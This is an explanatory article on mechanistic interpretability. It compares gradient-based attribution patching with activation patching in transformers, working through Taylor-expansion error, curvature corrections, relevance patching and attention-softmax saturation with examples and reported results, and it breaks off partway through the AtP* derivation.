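# When local sensitivity and intervention effects diverge in neural networks

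## What a derivative and an intervention each measure

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Much of this work starts by asking how much a part of the network matters for a particular output, which researchers commonly measure in two ways. They can take the derivative of the output with respect to the part, which gives how fast the output starts to change as the part's value moves slightly. Or they can intervene by setting the part to another value, rerunning the rest of the network, and measuring how far the output moves. The derivative takes far less compute, and the two results are often close, but sometimes one measure ranks a part near the top while the other puts it near zero.

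### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector of numbers for each token, called an embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each position in the text. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds to it, first through a set of attention heads and then through a block of neurons called the MLP (multilayer perceptron).

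Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the position it is updating, and a key and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key is an attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the stream. An MLP neuron works at a single position. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear activation function, and adds the result back to the stream along a fixed direction. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one number per vocabulary token, called the token's logit, and a softmax over the logits gives the model's probabilities for the next token.

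The remaining step is normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size before each block and again before the final matrix. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, omits normalisation from its equations for simplicity and notes that interpretability studies often do the same. The omission is fine for describing which part adds to which, but less suitable for measuring effects, because normalisation divides every contribution to the stream by a quantity that depends on all the others.

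A component is any internal part that a researcher can measure and change: a neuron, a head, a whole layer's output, or a direction in the space of activations. *Weight Patching* (2026), a paper on tracing behaviours to a model's weights, treats both heads and single neurons as units that add their outputs to the residual stream. If a transformer used only addition and multiplication by fixed matrices, a derivative would predict the result of any intervention exactly. The prediction can be wrong because the softmax, the products of queries with keys, the activation functions and the normalisation are nonlinear.

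### A task and a metric

A language model outputs tens of thousands of logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, so measuring how much something matters requires a single number, called the metric, M. A standard choice of M comes from a small grammatical task that many later experiments reuse. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains.

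The metric for IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across more than 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They attributed most of this behavior to 26 attention heads, some of which take on their role only when others are missing.

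Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives two reasons for using the logit difference rather than the probability of "Mary". First, many parts of the model raise the logits of both names, for example by recognising English or detecting that a name should come next, and their effects cancel in the subtraction. Second, the logit difference is close to a linear function of the final residual stream, which makes it easier to analyse. In GPT-2 small, the difference still includes a fixed bias of about one logit towards "John", the more common word, but averaging over pairs of sentences with the names exchanged cancels it.

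The choice of M alone can make the two measures disagree. One popular metric, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the unmodified model. It is never negative and equals zero for the unmodified model, so it is at its minimum there. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that its derivative with respect to every component is therefore zero at that point. An intervention on the same component can still produce a large KL divergence.

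### Interventions and their conventions

An intervention needs a replacement value, and the most controlled way to get one is to run the model on a second input that differs from the first in one respect. The clean run uses the original sentence, and the counterfactual run uses the altered one. For IOI, the alteration might change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". Wang and colleagues instead used three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. A component that only detects whether some name appeared twice should change under their alteration but not under the first, where both sentences contain a repeated name.

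Write a for a component's activation in the clean run, a′ for its activation in the counterfactual run, and δ = a′ − a for the shift between them. Each can be a single number or a vector. Activation patching runs the model on the clean input, overwrites a with a′, lets all later layers recompute, and reads off the metric. The intervention effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

The literature has several other names for the same operation, among them causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

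Ablation aims to remove a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over some reference set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on an unrelated input. Wang and colleagues considered zero ablation arbitrary, since later parts of the network may rely on a component's average value as a constant, and they found that it gave noisy results. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only what varies between inputs, such as which name a head is passing on. All three are interventions in the sense above with different choices of a′, and the choice can change the result considerably.

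Papers also differ in the direction they patch. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) starts from the altered input and restores clean activations one at a time. In one example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the altered one names the Colosseum. If restoring one component brings back the answer "Paris", that component evidently carried the information. The effect is rescaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Patching altered activations into the clean run instead tests whether the behaviour persists without the original activations. Nanda describes the first method as a search for sufficient components and the second as a search for necessary ones.

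From here on, the clean run is the base point unless a study used another. Effects are the new value minus the old, so a negative Δ means the component was supporting the behaviour and a positive Δ means it was opposing it. Some papers keep only the absolute value, which suits a ranking but hides which components suppress the correct answer. The notation matches *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), which treats activation patching as the reference and scores estimates that need less compute by their distance from it.

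### From the derivative to attribution patching

Local sensitivity is the derivative of M with respect to a component, evaluated at the component's current value. For a vector-valued component, it is the gradient ∇M(a), which has one slope for each entry. The derivative includes effects through later layers along every path from the component to the output, but it approximates each step as linear, using the slope from the clean run.

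On its own a slope is not an estimate of anything an intervention would do, because it leaves out how far the component moves. Multiplying by the shift supplies the distance. A first-order Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a smooth function near a point, gives

M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ,

and subtracting M(a) from both sides leaves an estimate of the intervention effect:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ.

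For zero ablation the shift is −a, so the estimate becomes −∇M(a) · a. Nanda introduced this use of the formula as attribution patching, in a write-up of work done at Anthropic. The linear approximation itself is older; in *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trace it to papers from 2016 and 2017. Nanda's version estimates the effect of restoring clean activations, so it uses the same formula but takes the gradient on the altered input.

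Attribution patching is appealing because it takes much less compute than activation patching, which needs a separate forward pass (a full run of the model) for every component it tests. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when a network is trained, works backwards from the metric and computes the derivative with respect to every activation in one pass. Attribution patching therefore needs a forward pass on each of the two inputs and one backward pass, after which each component takes only a subtraction and a dot product. Nanda calculates the saving for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small with 48 layers of 25 heads. Patching every head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, which makes it roughly 30,000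 times faster.

Testing individual neurons requires even more interventions. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, and researchers usually want an average over many prompts, so intervening on each combination separately is impractical. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, describe the same tradeoff in models of up to 32 billion parameters, where measuring effects exactly takes one intervention per component and estimating them all takes one backward pass.

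Because the estimate is linear, the estimate for an attention layer's output is exactly the sum of the estimates for its heads, and each head's estimate is the sum of its estimates over positions. A researcher can therefore split a component as finely as they like without new computation. True intervention effects need not add up this way. Even the estimates don't add up across layers, because an early head's estimate already includes its effects through later layers.

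Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking the highest-scoring components with real patches. Kramár and colleagues also use it as a filter, ranking all components by the estimate and patching from the top of the list down. How well this works depends on which errors the estimate makes. Patching a component that scores too high wastes only one forward pass, but a component that scores far too low is never patched, so the error goes unnoticed.

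### A worked example

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give a case small enough to check by hand. An attention score is a query times a key, and both depend on the same stream. Suppose each of these is a single number, where the stream holds a, the query is 4a, the key is 5a, and the score serves as M. Then M = 4a · 5a = 20a², and at a = 3 the query is 12, the key is 15 and the score is 180.

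Now set a to zero. The score falls to zero, so the intervention effect is −180. For the derivative, the product rule gives 4 · 15 + 12 · 5 = 120. The shift is −3, and the linear estimate is 120 · (−3) = −360, twice the true change. (Edin and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and print both numbers as positive.)

The doubling occurs because the product rule counts the same 180 twice. Its first term measures the effect of shrinking the query to zero while the key stays at 15, which lowers the score by 180. Its second term measures the effect of shrinking the key to zero while the query stays at 12, which lowers the score by another 180. But the score starts at 180, so it falls by only 180 when both shrink to zero.

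The size of the error depends on where a goes:

| a set to | Linear estimate | True change in M |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | −12 | −11.8 |
| 2 | −120 | −100 |
| 0 | −360 | −180 |
| −3 | −720 | 0 |
| 4 | +120 | +140 |

The two columns nearly match for a small nudge, because a derivative is defined by the effect of arbitrarily small changes, and they diverge as the shift grows. The estimate's accuracy also depends on the starting point. When a goes from 3 to 0, the estimate is twice the true change. A researcher patching in Nanda's direction would instead restore a from 0 to 3, and would get an estimate of 0 because the slope there is zero, although the true change is +180.

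The intervention's effect is exactly the shift, a′ − a, times the average slope between a and a′. Here the slope falls steadily from 120 at a = 3 to 0 at a = 0, so it averages 60, and the effect is 60 · (−3) = −180. Attribution patching uses the slope at the starting point instead of the average, which amounts to treating the slope as constant.

### The question behind each number

The example's three numbers are all correct, but they describe different quantities. The derivative, 120, is the rate at which the score changes per unit of a, for small changes from a's current value. The estimate, −360, is how much the score would change if a were set to zero and that rate stayed constant. The effect, −180, is how much the score actually changes when a is set to zero.

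Older work on explaining image and text classifiers drew much the same distinction. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) separate local attribution, which describes the response to an infinitesimal change, from global attribution, which describes what a feature contributes relative to a baseline. They give the example of an investor who has put $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another, where capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second. The next dollar should go into the second investment, where it would return almost ten times as much. But the first investment accounts for more of the final $115,000, contributing $105,000 compared with $10,000 from the second.

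The two rankings are opposite even though this model is linear, because one ranks by rate and the other by total. Multiplying each rate by the amount invested gives the exact total here. Attribution patching likewise multiplies the gradient by δ, but this does not account for a slope that changes between a and a′.

Whether a derivative or an intervention is more useful depends on the question. A derivative helps find the smallest change to an image that will fool a classifier, which is the practical use Ancona and colleagues give for it. Replacing a component shows what it contributed to a particular output, but the replacement value has to be specified because the result depends on it. In the table, setting a to 0 changes the score by −180, but setting it to −3 leaves the score unchanged, even though −3 is further from the original value.

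## The size of the gap: curvature and how well gradients predict interventions

In the worked example, attribution patching was wrong because the slope changed between a and a′. The same happens with components in a large network, and calculus gives an exact expression for the error. Researchers have measured this error in language models since 2023, with results that range from near-perfect agreement between estimated and actual effects to almost no correlation.

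### Deriving the error

Suppose a component moves in a straight line from a to a + δ, and let t be the fraction of the shift completed. The metric along the way is m(t) = M(a + tδ), and by the chain rule its slope is m′(t) = ∇M(a + tδ) · δ. Adding up the slope over the whole line gives the total change:

Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt.

The linear estimate, ∇M(a) · δ, is the slope at t = 0. Subtracting it from both sides leaves the error, E:

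E = ∫₀¹ [∇M(a + tδ) − ∇M(a)] · δ dt.

The estimate is exact if the slope stays constant, too high if the slope falls along the way (a concave curve), and too low if the slope rises.

Computing this integral takes gradients at many points between a and a′. A Taylor expansion with one more term approximates it from a alone. Write H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the component's entries, evaluated at a. Then

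E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ.

δᵀHδ is the curvature along the path, or how fast the slope is changing at the start. The factor of ½ appears because, at constant curvature, the change in slope grows evenly from zero, so its average over the path is half its final value. The remainder Φ comes from changes in the curvature. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance, Φ is no larger than L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift.

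In the product example, M = 20a², so the second derivative is 40 everywhere and the quadratic term is 20δ². Changing a from 3 to 0 gives a linear estimate of −360 and a quadratic term of 180, which add up to the true effect of −180. Changing a from 3 to −3 gives −720 + 720 = 0, which is also the true effect. Restoring a from 0 to 3 gives 0 + 180, so the whole effect comes from the quadratic term. The corrected estimate is exact for every change in a because the curvature is constant, which makes Φ zero. In a transformer, the curvature of the softmax, activation functions and normalisation varies, so the corrected estimate is only approximate.

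The linear estimate is more accurate for small shifts because it grows in proportion to δ, while the quadratic term grows in proportion to δ². A shift one tenth as large therefore has roughly one tenth the relative error.

### Integrated gradients

The path integral is the basis of a well-known method for explaining predictions, integrated gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, introduced it for the inputs of a network. The method moves the whole input from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to its actual value x. Each feature's score is its own shift times its average slope along that line:

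(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives it from the fundamental theorem of line integrals, and notes that the gradient may not exist everywhere in networks with ReLUs. A ReLU is an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it has a kink at zero. A few isolated kinks along the path don't invalidate the integral, but they do undermine the quadratic correction, because a ReLU's second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink.

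Attributions can satisfy completeness and still disagree with patching. If the query and key in the worked example are treated as separate components, setting either one alone to zero changes the score by −180. Integrated gradients moves both together and assigns −90 to each, which adds up to the joint change of −180. Other paths also satisfy completeness, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes, but they can split the total differently. Moving the query first and the key second would assign −180 to the query and 0 to the key.

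The integral recovers a patching effect only if the path moves one component and holds the rest of the input to the computation fixed. Zhang and Wang use this version, separately for each attention head, as a benchmark for accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten points per path take 10,240 backward passes for every prompt, and they estimate 25 GPU-days for one task. An ordinary patch gives the exact effect with one forward pass per head, so the integral is more useful for understanding the error than for avoiding patches.

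### Early correlations and relevance patching

In 2023, Syed and colleagues published one of the first direct comparisons of gradient estimates with measured intervention effects. They studied edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, in a four-layer model without MLPs that completes Python docstrings. A straight-line fit between the estimates and the measured effects had an R² of only 0.27. Its slope was 0.531, so the estimates were on average about twice as large as the measured effects.

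They also moved the activation of one outlier edge gradually from its clean value to its counterfactual value. The metric followed a concave curve, rising steeply at first and then flattening, so the initial slope overestimated the final change. The other outliers behaved similarly. Still, ranking edges by these inaccurate estimates recovered known circuits about as well as a much slower search that used real patches. A low R² on one small model is weak evidence about current models, but the work showed early on that inaccurate estimates can still produce a useful ranking.

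Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the speed of attribution patching and replaced the gradient. Their substitute comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique that passes a network's output backwards through the layers and tries to keep the total constant. The method, relevance patching, still multiplies a coefficient by the shift and takes the same number of passes. Only the rules for the backward pass change:

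- For normalisation, treat the divisor as a constant.
- For an activation function such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x, treat the factor as a constant.
- For a product of two quantities that both depend on the component, halve the gradient.

The rules for activation functions and products amount to replacing the slope at the current value with the average slope between zero and the current value. In the worked example, halving the gradient gives 60 instead of 120, and 60 · (−3) is exactly −180. For the small nudge from 3 to 2.9, however, it gives −6 when the true change is −11.8. The rule is right for removing a component and wrong for perturbing it slightly. Patches usually swap in a value from another run, which is neither, so whether the rules help is an empirical matter. (Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied the product rule to the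 gated MLPs of Qwen2 and Gemma 2, and used no special rule for attention.)

They tested eight models on 100 IOI prompts, with the two names swapped in the counterfactual. The table gives the Pearson correlations of attribution patching (first) and relevance patching (second) with activation patching, rounded to two decimal places.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
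| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
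| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

Relevance patching does better than the plain gradient in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The most striking improvement is for GPT-2 large's MLP outputs, where the correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.956. For attention outputs, the plain gradient was already good in most models, so there was little room to improve. Both methods are weak on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the set.

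Pearson correlation ignores scale, so estimates that were all double the true effects would still have a correlation of 1. A few extreme points can also dominate the result. Nanda had already reported that attribution patching fails on GPT-2 small's first MLP block, which works like an extension of the embedding, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show a clear mismatch at the same block. This one block probably accounts for much of the low correlation, so a value of 0.006 doesn't mean that every estimate was worthless.

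### A reliability score and a second-order correction

Zhang and Wang compute the quadratic term directly. The correction needs only the product Hδ, so they avoid computing the full Hessian, which would be impractical for a component with thousands of entries. To get Hδ, they compute the gradient, take its dot product with δ, and differentiate the result again. On Pythia-410M this takes 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

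Half of δᵀHδ is the leading part of the error. Dividing its size by the size of the linear estimate gives their reliability score:

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M(a) · δ|).

A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that curvature could cancel the estimate or double it. In the product example, the score is 0.5 for changing a from 3 to 0, about 0.02 for changing it to 2.9, and 1 for changing it to −3, where the true effect is zero. Computing the score requires no patch, but it uses information from a alone. If the metric is flat around a, as with a saturated attention softmax, the curvature may also be close to zero and the score can miss the problem.

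The correction adds ½δᵀHδ to the linear estimate, but for large shifts this can make the estimate less accurate. For example, if M = e^(−a) and a moves from 0 to 3, M changes by −0.95. The linear estimate is −3, and the quadratic term adds 4.5. The corrected estimate of +1.5 has the wrong sign and a larger error. The curve is steep and sharply bent at a = 0 but soon levels off, while the correction applies the initial curvature to the whole shift.

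To reduce the error, Zhang and Wang divide the shift into K equal steps, recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each, and add up the results. With five steps, the estimate for the exponential example is −0.88. In theory, the error bound shrinks as 1/K².

They tested the method on attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task. The tasks were IOI, factual completion and Greater-Than, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token. The table gives the mean error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

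| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| IOI | Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Greater-Than | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
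| Greater-Than | Gemma 2 2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Factual | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Factual | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| Factual | Gemma 2 2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Factual | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Factual | Gemma 2 9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

One step reduces the error in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception is Pythia-410M on IOI, where one step raises the error from 22% to 47%, and five steps bring it down to 18%. Zhang and Wang attribute the failure to shifts too large for the Taylor approximation, as in the exponential example.

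Curvature along the path can't easily explain the errors that remain, because adding points doesn't reduce them. As the number of points grows, integrated gradients on a single head should converge to the patching effect, so its error should approach zero. But on Pythia-410M IOI the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. On factual completion with the same model it was 63.9% with 10 points, almost the same as with the five-step correction. Some of the remaining error may come from a mismatch between what the estimates and the reference patches measure. If so, the drop from the first column to the last is a better guide than the first column to the error caused by linearising, and for factual completion that drop is small.

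Underestimating a head's effect can cause an analysis to miss it. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11) belongs to the IOI circuit and ranks 7th of 144 heads by activation patching, with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 heads from that ranking would not have tested it. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score of 1.32 also correctly flags the original estimate as suspect.

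Such rescues matter near a cutoff but barely change the overall ranking. Kendall's τ (a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orders) between the attribution-patching and patching rankings ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, depending on the model and task. The one-step correction never raised it by more than 0.015. Most heads have effects close to zero, so their order probably means little under any method.

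The score is more reliable when it passes an estimate than when it flags one. On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were that far off, compared with about 3% of those that passed. Many of the mistakes involve tiny shifts or effects, where relative error is unstable. When Zhang and Wang excluded either the quarter of components with the smallest shifts or the quarter with the smallest effects, the score separated good estimates from bad ones almost perfectly.

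### Whether the curvature is local or downstream

A correction that needs less compute would use only the patched component's own nonlinearity. For a neuron with activation function f and input z, this is the second derivative f″(z), which has a simple formula. Zhang and Wang compared it with the curvature of the full network from the neuron to the metric. The full curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting with f″(z) produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. They conclude that the response of the downstream network causes most of the error, and that fixes aimed at the component can't remove it.

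The conclusion is sound for attention heads, because a head's output goes through one fixed matrix into the residual stream, and any nonlinearity in its effect must arise downstream. For neurons, Zhang and Wang's measurements are evidence against it. Overwriting a neuron's input z with its counterfactual value has the same effect as overwriting its output f(z) with the matching counterfactual output. The linear estimates of that effect differ only because the estimate at the input also approximates f by a straight line. In Pythia-2.8B the median error was 35.4% at the input and 6.2% at the output, and in Pythia-410M it was 35.2% and 4.3%. Most of the error at a neuron's input therefore comes from the neuron's activation function.

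Comparing with f″(z) alone was also a hard test for a local correction. By the chain rule, the full curvature is f″(z) times the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output, plus a term for curvature further downstream. Leaving out the slope could explain part of the 750%. For neurons, a simple remedy is to take the gradient after the activation function, where a linear estimate is already accurate to within a few per cent.

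### Learning the error from a few exact patches

The October 2026 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues uses a pattern observed in the errors rather than calculus. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign, so measuring a few components exactly helps correct the estimates for the others. Their method, Guided-AP, makes 256 exact patches per layer. It uses 64 of them on a sample spread evenly across large and small estimates, takes the median error in that sample, and shifts every unmeasured estimate by that amount. It uses the other 192 on the components with the largest estimates.

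On the MLP neurons of Gemma 2 9B, Guided-AP left 17% to 26% less error than patching only the largest estimates with the same computing time. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. These gains are worthwhile, but the uncorrected estimates were already good. In the Gemma comparison, attribution patching without correction had a total error of only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect. For IOI, patching the largest estimates reduced the error from 1.47% to 1.29%, while Guided-AP reduced it to 0.95%.

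The errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over more prompts makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. Zhang and colleagues averaged the effects of attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B over 100 prompts and found that most of the remaining errors had the same sign. On factual completion, correcting for each head's typical error, learned from 50 other prompts, cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. On IOI with Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because the procedure measured heads mainly on prompts where the heads' estimated effects were large, and errors on those prompts may be atypical.

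In their timings, the second-order correction was slower than exact patching. Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons in a Gemma layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task. The five-step correction took about 169 seconds for just 256 neurons, and reduced the IOI error only from 1.47% to 1.31%. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 patches, because patches run efficiently in batches.

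To reduce computation, Zhang and Wang compute one Hessian-vector product for all heads together and read off each head's part. But each part then includes the head's interactions with the shifts of all the other heads, as well as its own curvature. For the median head in Qwen3-8B on IOI, the combined size of those interactions was 77 times the head's own curvature when all 1,152 heads were included. For a single suspicious component, running the patch is simpler.

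### Where the two measures agree

Practitioners often find that gradients predict intervention effects well. According to Zhang and Wang, Heimersheim and Nanda note in their guide to activation patching that effects are often approximately linear. Zhang and Wang's broader surveys support this, since the median error on attention heads across four models was between 4% and 7%. Zhang and Wang also tested features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation above 0.999 with the true effects on IOI.

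Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) found a similar result outside language in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*. They trained transformers to forecast simulated time series, then used gradients to recover which past values cause which future ones. To check the gradient-based scores, they changed each input by one standard deviation and measured the average change in the forecast. The scores correlated highly with the intervention effects, and more so when the simulated system was linear. The models had at most four layers and took continuous numbers as input. The scores used LRP rules of the kind in relevance patching and were averaged over many samples, so the study did not test the raw derivative at a single point.

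They also prove that, under conditions on smoothness and on the range of the data, a past value has no influence on the next one exactly when the derivative of the log-probability with respect to that past value is zero throughout the data. Intuitively, the path integral adds up slopes, so it is zero if the slope is zero everywhere. A derivative at one input can miss a dependence that a derivative averaged over all inputs would detect. The theorem concerns whether an influence exists, and a large average slope still doesn't give the effect of a particular intervention.

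In the settings where gradients predict interventions well, the shift is small and the path from it to the metric is nearly linear. One head, one neuron's output or one feature usually contributes a small part of the residual stream, so changing it barely alters the normalisation or the later attention patterns. Replacing the whole stream at some layer is a much larger change. The median prediction error for that replacement was 45% in Pythia-410M and 42% in GPT-2 small, while replacing an MLP layer's full output in Qwen2.5-1.5B gave 46%.

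The choice of intervention matters for the same reason. In Gemma 2 2B, the median error on attention heads was 7.4% when the counterfactual changed a single token, 16.1% for resample ablation, and 18.3% for zero ablation. The metric also adds some curvature. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the error was 33% when the metric was the correct token's logit and 41% when it was the token's log-probability, which passes through a final softmax.

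Agreement can also be good across thousands of components even when a few estimates are badly wrong. In one GPT-2 example, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

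## Saturation: a zero derivative at a component that matters

A component can account for nearly all of an output and still have a derivative close to zero. This happens when the output has leveled off, so that changing the component slightly barely changes the output, even though removing the component would change it a lot. Researchers call this saturation. Attribution patching uses the derivative to estimate the effect of an intervention, so it can underestimate the effect of a saturated component and miss that component.

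### A curve that levels off

The function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) rises steeply from 0 and levels off just below 1. At x = 1 the output is 0.993, and the derivative, 5e^(−5x), has fallen to 0.034. Setting x to zero changes it by −1, so the linear estimate of the effect is −0.034. The true effect is −0.993, about 29 times as large.

The second-order correction hardly helps. The second derivative at x = 1 is −0.168, and adding half of it only brings the estimate to −0.118. Zhang and Wang's reliability score does give a warning here, because it is 2.5 and their threshold is 0.3. But the score can fall below the threshold if the component also reaches the output by another route. Suppose M = x + f(x), which adds a linear route. The first-order estimate for removing x is now −1.034 and the true effect is −1.993, yet the score is only 0.08. The score is low because the linear route supplies nearly all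 of the slope, which is large compared with the curvature from the saturated route. Components of a transformer usually reach the output by many routes, so a low score doesn't rule out saturation on one of them.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 multiplies x by the average slope between 0 and 1, which gives exactly f(1) − f(0) = 0.993. In practice, a program samples the slope at a few points, so the result depends on where they fall. Sampling at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives 0.578, because more than half of the function's rise occurs before 0.2. Moving each point back by 0.1 gives 0.953.

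Many activation functions have flat stretches like this. The sigmoid and tanh flatten for large positive and large negative inputs. ReLU is exactly flat for negative inputs, and GELU is nearly flat for strongly negative ones. A flat stretch is harmless if the clean and counterfactual values both lie on it, because patching then changes little and the derivative correctly predicts a small effect. The failure that Kramár and colleagues describe occurs when the clean value lies on a flat stretch and the counterfactual value lies outside it.

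### Attention weights near one and near zero

The softmax in an attention head saturates in the same way. With two keys, the weight on the first key is a sigmoid of the gap g between their scores:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), with derivative α(1 − α).

At a gap of 6, α is 0.9975 and the derivative is 0.0025. If a patch reverses the gap to −6, α falls to 0.0025, a change of −0.995, and the head switches almost entirely from one position to the other. The linear estimate of this change is 0.0025 · (−12), or about −0.03. With more than two keys, the curve has the same shape as long as only one key's score changes, because the other scores then act as a constant.

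The derivative is just as small when the weight is near 0. A key with a weight of 0.0025 looks irrelevant because nudging its score has almost no effect. But raising the score by s multiplies the odds α/(1 − α) by e^s, so the weight reaches one half when s = log((1 − α)/α), or about log(1/α) for small α. For a weight of 0.0025, this takes a rise of about 6. A rise of 3 brings the weight only to about 0.05, while a rise of 12 brings it to 0.9975.

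The required rise grows only logarithmically as the weight shrinks, so even very small weights need only a moderate rise. A weight of one in a thousand needs about 7, and one in a million needs about 14. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found that changing a model's state along a direction chosen by training can raise the attention to a position even when ordinary patching, which copies the whole state from the other input, leaves that attention unchanged.

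### Recomputing the softmax in AtP*

Computing the softmax itself takes very little time compared with running the rest of the network. Kramár and colleagues use this in AtP*, their corrected version of attribution patching. When the patched component is a query or a key, AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly and applies the linear approximation only to what comes after them. For a query, the steps are:

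1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and store its queries.
2. Run it on the clean input, store the keys and attention weights, and backpropagate to get the derivative of M with respect to each attention weight.
3. Combine the counterfactual query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives exactly the weights that a real patch would produce.
4. Subtract the clean weights, multiply each difference by the derivative for that weight, and add up the products.

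The estimate is therefore

Δ ≈ Σₖ (αₖ′ − αₖ) · ∂M/∂αₖ,

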